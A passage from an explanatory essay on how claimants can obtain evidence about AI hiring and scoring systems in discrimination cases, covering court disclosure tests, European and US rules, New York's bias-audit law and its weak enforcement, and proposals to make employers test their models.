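A California court that refused disclosure relied partly on published validation studies. In *State v Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey court ordered disclosure after noting that TrueAllele's developer had written six of the seven peer-reviewed studies submitted to it. The defence had also pointed to a similar program, FST. Auditors found that FST left out certain DNA data. Its documentation did not mention this omission, which was later shown to overstate the likelihood of guilt. The auditors could find it only because another court had ordered disclosure of FST's code.

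The 21 refusals are worrying because people's freedom was at stake, but they are a poor guide to discrimination claims, which often do not require source code. The woman in the example could learn much more by running pairs of CVs through the finished model than by reading its code.

Companies also argue that the AI system did not make the decision. State Farm, sued over its handling of Black homeowners' insurance claims, admitted using almost two dozen automated tools but said that employees decided each claim individually. If a court accepts this, the claimants will find it harder to sue as a group. The argument can also expose a company to other claims. UnitedHealth said that a model for predicting what care patients would need was only a guide for its doctors. It had promised in its policies that doctors would make the decisions, and a court let patients sue for breach of contract on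 the theory that the model had made them instead.

### A test for access

Cen and colleagues identify seven kinds of access that companies usually have and claimants lack. In the shortlisting example, they look like this:

| Kind of access | Employer and vendor | Claimant |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The vendor can run it on any CV | None |
| Data | The vendor has the training data and the employer has the 2,000 CVs | Her own CV |
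| Documentation | Design records, test reports and the contract | Perhaps the public brochure |
| Logs | Scores, dates and model versions | A rejection email |
| Expertise | The vendor's engineers | Whatever expert she can afford |
| Computing power | The vendor's servers | A laptop |
| Infrastructure | Software for preparing CVs and running tests | None |

The last three rows matter even after a court orders disclosure. In the *New York Times*' copyright case against OpenAI, the company gave the newspapers' lawyers two virtual machines to search its training data. After the lawyers had spent more than 150 hours searching, the programs and search results on one machine were deleted, and each side blamed the other.

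One kind of access can sometimes replace another. The claimant doesn't need the model's weights if the vendor will run her tests and let an independent expert watch. The researchers propose a three-part test for judges that builds on this idea.

First, the judge asks whether the claimant can already prove her case, and whether she could prove it with everything the other side has. She should get more access only if the answer to the first question is no and the answer to the second is yes. Taken literally, the second question can't be answered before the judge has seen the evidence, because if the model treats women fairly, no amount of access will prove that it doesn't. The judge would have to ask whether the evidence could prove the claim if the claim were true. On that reading, the woman in the example passes. The researchers also allow a judge to treat several companies as one if together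 they control the evidence, which would stop the employer and vendor from each referring her to the other for it.

Second, the judge works out the least access needed to reproduce the basis of the claim. For a hiring case, the researchers suggest being able to query the system, information about how the employer used it, and possibly a sample of applications. In the example, that means running CVs through the model, knowing the settings and the cut-off of 65, and having enough of the 2,000 applications to see whether the gap between 30% and 21% reappears. The claimant can ask for different access if its ratio of benefit to risk is at least as high as that of this minimum.

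The researchers measure the benefit by what it would cost the claimant to obtain equivalent access herself, and the risk by the vendor's possible loss multiplied by its likelihood. This can give strange results. Suppose that imitating the minimum access would cost her $40,000 and that granting it would put $4,000 at risk. The ratio is 10. She asks for the model's weights instead. Rebuilding the model would cost $2 million, a leak would cost the vendor the same amount, and the chance of a leak is 5%:

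$2,000,000 / (0.05 × $2,000,000) = 20

Her request passes, although the weights would add almost nothing to the evidence from a test with pairs of CVs. If a model is worth what it costs to rebuild, the ratio is one divided by the chance of a leak, so the model's cost does not affect it.

Cen and colleagues give an example in which a publisher sues the developer of a language model, and they think a request for the full weights would probably fail. They chose replacement cost because nobody can know before the trial how much a piece of evidence would help. But a judge can usually compare two requests and ask what the more intrusive one would add, which seems a better test than the ratio.

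In the third step, the company can propose an alternative that serves the same purpose. It might offer a secure room, release the evidence in stages, or even let the court draw an adverse inference, which means assuming that the missing evidence would have hurt the company's case. HR Dive reports one safeguard from *Mobley*, where Workday's list of employers was to go to a third-party administrator. But the alternative must not have a lower ratio than the original request. With the numbers above, this rule would prevent the vendor from offering queries in place of the weights, even though a judge would surely want that exchange.

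The adverse inference is also awkward when the vendor is not being sued, because the employer would lose the case over information the vendor kept secret.

The test's best feature is that every claimant who passes the first step is entitled to the minimum. For the woman in the example, a judge could order the vendor to keep the version that scored her, run a set of paired CVs chosen by her expert, and report the scores. The employer would provide the 2,000 results without names. If the pairs showed a penalty, she could ask for more evidence. American judges already order evidence in stages like this. In *Zubulake v UBS Warburg*, a sex discrimination case from the early 2000s, the court had the bank restore a sample of old email tapes before deciding whether to restore the rest, and made the claimant pay part of the cost.

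### What European courts and equality bodies can do

Europe has no general equivalent of American discovery, and national rules on disclosure vary. British tribunals can order anyone in Great Britain to disclose relevant documents, including a vendor that is not a party, but they may be unable to compel a vendor in California. In *Science Research Council v Nassé* (1979), a dispute over confidential reports on job candidates, the House of Lords held that confidentiality alone does not justify withholding documents in a discrimination case. If disclosure is necessary for a fair hearing, the tribunal should inspect the documents and consider whether covering up names or other details would be enough.

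The vendor's lawyers might also find it harder to protect routine bias tests from disclosure in Britain. In *Waugh v British Railways Board* (1979), the railway had prepared a report on a fatal collision both to improve safety and to obtain legal advice for the expected lawsuit. The House of Lords ordered disclosure because preparing for the lawsuit was not the report's dominant purpose. A company that tests its model mainly to improve it would face the same objection.

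The EU's main tool for trade secrets is confidential review by an authority or court, as in *Dun & Bradstreet*. This protects the vendor better than open disclosure, but doesn't let the vendor alone decide what is secret. However, a judge who examines a model's weights without help is unlikely to notice that the model penalises membership of women's sports clubs. The claimant's lawyer would know to ask about that, but may not be allowed to see the file. An independent expert who can take questions from both sides would largely solve this problem.

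Equality bodies may be able to obtain more evidence. Under Article 77 of the AI Act, public bodies that protect fundamental rights can request documents that the Act requires companies to keep. If the documents are not enough to show whether someone's rights were breached, these bodies can ask the market surveillance authority, which enforces the Act, to organise a technical test of the system. In 2025 the European Commission proposed sending the document requests through that authority as well. Two EU directives from 2024 also require member states to let equality bodies investigate suspected discrimination, give them effective access to the information they need, and allow them to take part in court cases.

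An equality body could use these powers to combine data from ten employers, which no single applicant could easily do. But the evidence would go to the equality body, not the applicant, who may depend on that body's willingness to take up her case. The power to request AI Act documents will also be of little use in recruitment cases before December 2027, when vendors must start producing most of them.

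Courts can also draw an inference against an employer that refuses to disclose evidence. Under the *Meister* ruling, an employer's silence can help to raise a presumption of discrimination. Once the burden of proof has passed to the employer, the court hardly needs the inference, because an employer that withholds its evidence has failed to prove its case. The inference therefore matters most in Europe before the burden passes, and throughout an American disparate treatment case, where the claimant always has to persuade the court.

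American courts are more lenient than they once were toward parties that lose evidence. In *Zubulake*, UBS staff had deleted emails, and the judge told the jury it could assume the emails would have hurt the bank. The jury awarded more than $29 million. Since 2015, federal judges have been able to give such an instruction about lost electronic records only if the party that lost them intended to deprive the other side of them. An employer that carelessly let its vendor delete the old model would probably avoid the instruction.

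### The Product Liability Directive

The EU has adopted a stronger rule for defective products. Its revised Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI, and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. If an injured person presents enough facts to make a claim plausible, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. Disclosure must be limited to what is necessary and proportionate, and trade secrets must be protected. If the defendant does not comply, the court must presume that the product was defective, though the defendant can rebut the presumption.

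The woman in the example could not use this to claim for losing a place on a shortlist, because the directive compensates people only for death, injury, property damage, and the loss or corruption of data. Its preamble states that discrimination and purely financial losses "should not by themselves trigger liability". She could try to claim if the rejection had caused a medically recognised psychological illness, but she would have to link the illness to a defect in the software, meaning that the software was less safe than people are entitled to expect.

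Legislators could copy the presumption into equality law, but they would have to decide whom it should bind. The directive is aimed mainly at manufacturers, who normally have the evidence about their own products, while a discrimination claim is usually against the employer. If the vendor refused to cooperate, the employer would be penalized for failing to obey a disclosure order that it could not obey, unless it had secured a right to the evidence when it bought the system.

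## Whether the law pushes deployers towards verifiable systems

An employer that has a right to its vendor's evidence, keeps old versions of the model and tests them is much better placed in court than one that does none of this. Discrimination law might therefore lead employers to choose models whose behaviour outsiders can check, whether or not a statute requires it.

The law pushes deployers towards verifiable systems only if five conditions hold. People who suspect discrimination must bring claims, and enough of those claims must reach the stage where the employer has to prove something. Courts must be able to tell strong evidence from weak, and the evidence they find strong must concern what the model does, not only the paperwork around it. Finally, losing a case must cost the employer more than testing the system would.

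These conditions multiply, so one weak condition can undo the whole incentive. Suppose the shortlisting employer expects a 2% chance each year that a rejected applicant sues and a 25% chance that the claim gets far enough for the employer to have to prove its case. Good tests would then lower its chance of losing by 40 percentage points, and losing would cost $500,000. On average, the tests save it this much a year:

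0.02 × 0.25 × 0.40 × $500,000 = $1,000

If the tests cost $20,000, the employer won't pay for them. But if the vendor has 100 such customers and one set of tests would serve them all, the tests save $100,000 in total. With these invented figures, the incentive is strong for a vendor that bears its customers' losses or has to compete for their business, but negligible for an employer acting alone.

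### Few claims and slow cases

People rarely sue over discrimination they can't see. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2020), in *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence*, adds that the organisation responsible may not see it either. A bank whose website refuses loans automatically may not know that it refuses women more often than men.

There seems to be no reliable count of discrimination claims about AI, but the early ones include some unusually easy cases. Wright and colleagues note in *Null Compliance* (2024) that the EEOC's first settlement over automated hiring, in 2023, concerned software that rejected all older applicants. That rule is much easier to detect than a small deduction from older applicants' scores.

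The claims people do bring move slowly. The case against Workday was more than two years old when the law firm Fisher Phillips described it as "still in its early stages", and its central question is still undecided. In their review of AI lawsuits, Cen and colleagues found that many cases end before trial, often because the claimant can't get the decisive facts, though the cases they reviewed can't show how often this happens to discrimination claims.

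A case can still influence employers without reaching judgment. Cen and colleagues report that companies often settled when court-ordered disclosure revealed clear flaws in a system. A company with good tests can presumably settle for less, or refuse to settle. In response to an early procedural ruling in the Workday case, Fisher Phillips advised employers to ask vendors how they test for bias and to monitor their own results.

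### What courts accept

Judges have sometimes accepted general studies in place of a test that fits the case, although they demanded more than the hurried validation study in *Albemarle* and the vendor's assurances in *Bridges*. In *State v Loomis* (2016), a criminal defendant objected that he could not examine COMPAS, the proprietary software that had rated his risk of reoffending. Wisconsin's supreme court allowed judges to consider such scores in sentencing, partly because earlier studies had found the software reasonably accurate. The court knew that nobody had validated it on people in Wisconsin, but required a written warning about this instead of a study. *Loomis* was mainly about due process, but an employer could similarly argue that a vendor's study of other companies' staff is enough.

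Many judges also lack training in statistics. In 2001, Gatowski and colleagues published a survey of 400 American state judges in which only 4% showed a clear understanding of error rates. A judge can still reach the right answer if both sides have experts who explain the figures and point out each other's mistakes, but a rejected applicant may not be able to afford an expert.

Courts may also reward procedures that haven't been shown to work. A 2011 study by Edelman and colleagues of more than 1,000 federal court opinions on employment discrimination from 1965 to 1999 found that judges had increasingly treated the existence of a grievance procedure or an anti-discrimination policy as a sign of fair treatment, often without asking whether it was effective. If judges treat AI the same way, an employer could get much of the legal benefit of testing from a policy document and an annual certificate.

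### New York's bias audits

New York City has tried to require evidence directly. Local Law 144, which the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection has enforced since July 2023, bars employers from using an automated tool for hiring or promotion decisions unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool.

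*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación et al., 2025) describes what an audit must contain. If the tool selects people, the auditor reports the selection rate and the selection-rate ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two. If the tool gives scores, the auditor calculates the ratio from the share of each group that scored above the median. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a very low one and keep using the tool without breaking this law.

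An audit based on the median score can make a model look better than its results. In the shortlisting example, the ratio is 0.70 at the cut-off of 65. If men's and women's scores follow bell curves with the same spread, about 556 men and 444 women score above the median, which gives a ratio of 0.80. The audit would then place the model at the four-fifths guideline, although the shortlist is well below it.

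The required figures don't cover age or disability. They also don't show whether the score predicts good work or whether a less discriminatory model was available. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) points out that the rules let the auditor decide how to access the model, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. An employer can leave out data from particular periods, as long as it discloses this.

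Gerchick and colleagues collected all the audits they could find up to November 2024, 116 in 44 reports. In 53% of the audits, at least one ratio was below 0.8, always for a racial group or a combination of race and sex. But many of the figures were weak evidence of how the tool had treated the employer's own applicants. The rules let employers pool their data with other users of the same tool, and readers often couldn't tell how much came from the employer that posted the audit. JetBlue, Pfizer and two other companies appeared to have published some of the same results for tools from the vendor HireVue.

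When there is too little real data, auditors may use test data, as they did in 16% of the reports. In some of these audits, the auditor generated applicants' scores with a random number function, which gives all groups similar scores on average, however the real tool scores them.

Most audits also lacked the race or sex of some applicants, which can change the result. Suppose an employer shortlists 300 of 1,000 men and 250 of 1,000 women, a ratio of 0.83, and another 200 applicants didn't state their sex. If all 200 were women and none were shortlisted, the women's rate would be 250 out of 1,200 and the ratio would fall to 0.69. If all 200 were women and all were shortlisted, the ratio would be 1.25. When Gerchick and colleagues calculated such limits for the published audits, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. They accept that the applicants with missing data are unlikely to all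 belong to one group. When they assumed instead that these applicants had the same mix of groups as the others, 28% of the ratios could have been below 0.8.

### Who published an audit

In late 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 students look for audits from 391 employers, spending up to half an hour on each employer. The students found audits from 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had published an audit. Most of the employers sampled hire Cornell graduates, so rates may differ among other employers.

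The other 373 employers had not necessarily broken the law. Some may not have used such a tool, and others may have used one that the law doesn't cover. It covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers with identical software can therefore have different duties, and each judges for itself which duties it has. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One used automated tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York, so the law led it to avoid the audit rather than make its tools easier to check.

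Groves and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 experts and practitioners for *Auditing Work* and concluded that the law had failed to create an effective auditing regime.

Weak enforcement is part of the reason. The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the city's enforcement "ineffective" in December 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). When the comptroller's staff phoned the city's helpline about hiring tools, 75% of the calls never reached the right department. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that one caller was advised to complain to the employer. Complaints were extremely rare, and the department had not looked into why.

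The department had reviewed the audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller found at least 17 possible violations in the same set. Timko and Schmidt, who work for a firm that sells these audits, explain that the 32 names came from researchers' lists of employers that had published an audit. Employers that had published nothing therefore attracted less attention from the city.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. It accepted 10 of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but declined to look for violations before receiving complaints. It may still become stricter. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that a new commissioner, Sam Levine, has more money, more staff and a new data analysis division, and that algorithmic decisions are among his early priorities.

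### Why an employer might prefer not to know

An employer that tests its model may produce evidence against itself. Suppose the shortlisting employer orders its first test in June and learns that the model has deducted points for career breaks since January. It can remove the deduction to protect itself against claims over later decisions. But everyone it rejected between January and June could learn from the test report what they could sue over. The employer can't easily undo those rejections, and the longer it has used the model, the more a test might cost it.

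The New York law adds to this risk because employers must publish their audit results. Its fines reach $1,500 per violation per day. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year and note that a discrimination lawsuit can cost much more. An employer with a bad result may therefore find it cheaper to break the audit law than to publish evidence that could be used in a lawsuit.

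Some employers seem to have decided against publishing poor audit results. Auditors told Groves and colleagues that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below the four-fifths guideline. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then didn't publish it. In the audits that Wright and colleagues found, only nine of 386 ratios were below 0.8. Employers publishing mainly good results would explain this, but the researchers could not prove that it was the cause. They also knew of one employer that had taken down an audit with two low ratios and did not answer their questions.

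An employer can reduce the risk by testing through its lawyers. DLA Piper suggests that employers consider a privileged review of their existing audits, and the ruling on Workday's bias tests shows that privilege can protect even the underlying data. Such a review may well lead the employer to fix its model, which would help applicants. But it doesn't make the model's behaviour verifiable, because outsiders can't see the results.

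The federal retreat from disparate impact weakens the incentive further. In Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026), labour economists report that fewer new clients have asked for broad bias audits in recent years. One of them, Dubravka Tosic, still recommends collecting the data, because a company that is sued will need it. Stefanie Camfield, a lawyer who advises employers, tells clients that few of today's decisions will reach court before the current president leaves office. These accounts are anecdotal and come from people who sell advice and statistical services.

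Ignorance about its AI system helps an employer less in Europe and Britain, because once the burden of proof shifts to the employer, an employer without evidence loses, just as one with bad evidence does.

### California and Colorado

California has tried to discourage employers from leaving their automated systems untested for bias. Under its employment regulations, in force since October 2025, evidence of anti-bias testing is relevant to a discrimination claim or a defence, and so is the lack of such evidence. A court can consider how good, recent and broad the testing was, what it found and how the employer responded. Employers must also keep data from their automated systems for four years. PYMNTS's *California Tightens Scrutiny of AI Hiring Tools Amid Reports of Racial Bias* (2026) describes growing attention from state regulators.

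The rule improves the position of an employer that tests and then acts on the results. If the shortlisting employer had found the deduction for career breaks and removed it within a month, it could present both facts to the court. If it had tested nothing, the claimant could use that against it. An employer that kept its tests privileged would have little evidence to present. But the regulations don't require anyone to test, and testing isn't a complete defence. An employer that found the deduction and left it in place would probably be worse off than if it had never tested.

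Colorado has moved away from compulsory assessments. Its 2024 AI Act would have given companies that use high-risk systems a duty of care and required them to do impact assessments, but the state replaced it in May 2026, before it took effect. Robert Rodriguez, the senator who sponsored both laws, called the first one "pretty aggressive", according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026).

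Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), a company that rejects someone with the help of an automated system must describe the system's role in plain language within 30 days. The person can ask for the system's name, version number and developer, and for the types and sources of personal data it used. They can also have wrong data corrected and, where commercially reasonable, have the decision reviewed by a trained person with the authority to change it. For at least three years, companies must keep records that show their compliance.

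The version number could be the most useful item for the woman in the shortlisting example, because she could ask the vendor to preserve that version before it disappears. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) explains that the law also affects who pays: in lawsuits under the state's discrimination laws, courts will divide liability between vendor and deployer according to fault. The vendor can't use its contract to pass its share to the employer. In the calculation at the start of this section, this division of liability gives the party that can test most cheaply a reason to do so.

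But none of these duties requires a test for bias. Only the attorney general can enforce them, and until 2030 companies generally get 60 days to correct a violation. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* criticizes the law because individuals can't sue under it and because it exempts many of the industries most likely to use such systems. Individuals can still sue under ordinary discrimination law.

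The start date, 1 January 2027, is not certain either. Elon Musk's company xAI challenged the 2024 Act, and Davis Wright Tremaine reports that a federal court barred the attorney general from enforcing that Act or its replacement until 14 days after it rules on xAI's request for an injunction. The October draft of the state's rules kept the January date. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, Crenshaw (2026) asked for at least twelve months after the final rules. The attorney general's office had offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations", which the Chamber considered too vague to base plans on.

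### Three ways to strengthen the incentive

Black and colleagues propose a legal duty to search for less discriminatory models, which would stop employers from benefiting when nobody has looked for one. The usual objection is cost, but Cen and colleagues argue that their method of estimating the accuracy-disparity frontier from small models would make the search cheaper for both developers and claimants. A more serious objection is that a firm can search only for show, as some lenders do, so the duty would have to set in advance how much accuracy a firm must be willing to give up for a less discriminatory model. The duty should also fall mainly on vendors, since most employers can't retrain the model they bought.

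A court could also presume that a missing record would have hurt the party that should have kept it. An employer would then gain nothing by deleting its logs. But records also disappear for innocent reasons, such as privacy rules or a vendor's deletion schedule. The presumption would be fairest if it covered a short list of records that the law already requires, such as the model version and the applicant's score, and if the employer could rebut it with other evidence.

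The third proposal, a safe harbour, would shield employers from some or all liability if they audit their systems. Wright and colleagues point out that no federal body has offered one to employers that publish audits under a local law, so complying with that law leaves them exposed to liability. The objection is that a safe harbour could also protect employers whose audits are poor. If New York's audits qualified, an employer could escape liability with a table of ratios computed from random scores, and the applicants wronged by its real model would get nothing.

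American credit law has a narrower version. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, borrowers generally can't use the results of a lender's voluntary self-test against it if the lender corrects any likely violations. The protection covers tests that create new information, such as sending in test applicants, but not an analysis of existing loan files. A similar rule for hiring could protect the results of a test with paired CVs if the employer fixed any likely violations, while claimants could still obtain the figures 300 and 210. Applicants rejected before the fix would lose useful evidence, but without the protection the employer might never have run the test. Such a rule seems better than immunity for anyone with an audit.

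### Consistency and faithful reasons

Even if employers publish better group statistics, these reveal little about other behaviour people may want to verify. A lottery that picked 510 of the 2,000 applicants would have a selection-rate ratio close to 1 on average, which is an excellent result in a New York audit. But if the employer ran the lottery twice, about 38% of applicants would get a different result the second time. Conversely, a model can be perfectly consistent and still deduct five points from every applicant who went to a girls' school.

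Group statistics also can't show whether an employer gives people the true reasons for its decisions. If the employer told the claimant that she lacked experience when the model had penalised her career break, the ratio would still be 0.70. The pressure to give true reasons comes from other rules, such as the European right to an explanation and the American duty to explain credit refusals. Colorado's law requires that the person reviewing a decision can understand the principal factors behind the score, but its listed duties don't include checking that the factors the vendor names are the ones that changed the score.

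Discrimination law could still help indirectly, because the same preparations serve several kinds of test. An employer that wants to run paired CVs needs the version of the model that made the decision, its settings and a way to run it again. With those, it can also score one CV a hundred times to measure consistency, or remove the career break to see whether the stated reason was true, with almost no extra work. New York's law does little to encourage this. Gerchick and colleagues found it hard to compare audits from 2023 and 2024, partly because nothing showed whether the tool had changed in between. They recommend that future laws require a version number in every audit. Even with a version number, nobody can rerun the decision or produce a zero-knowledge proof about it if the vendor has deleted the model.
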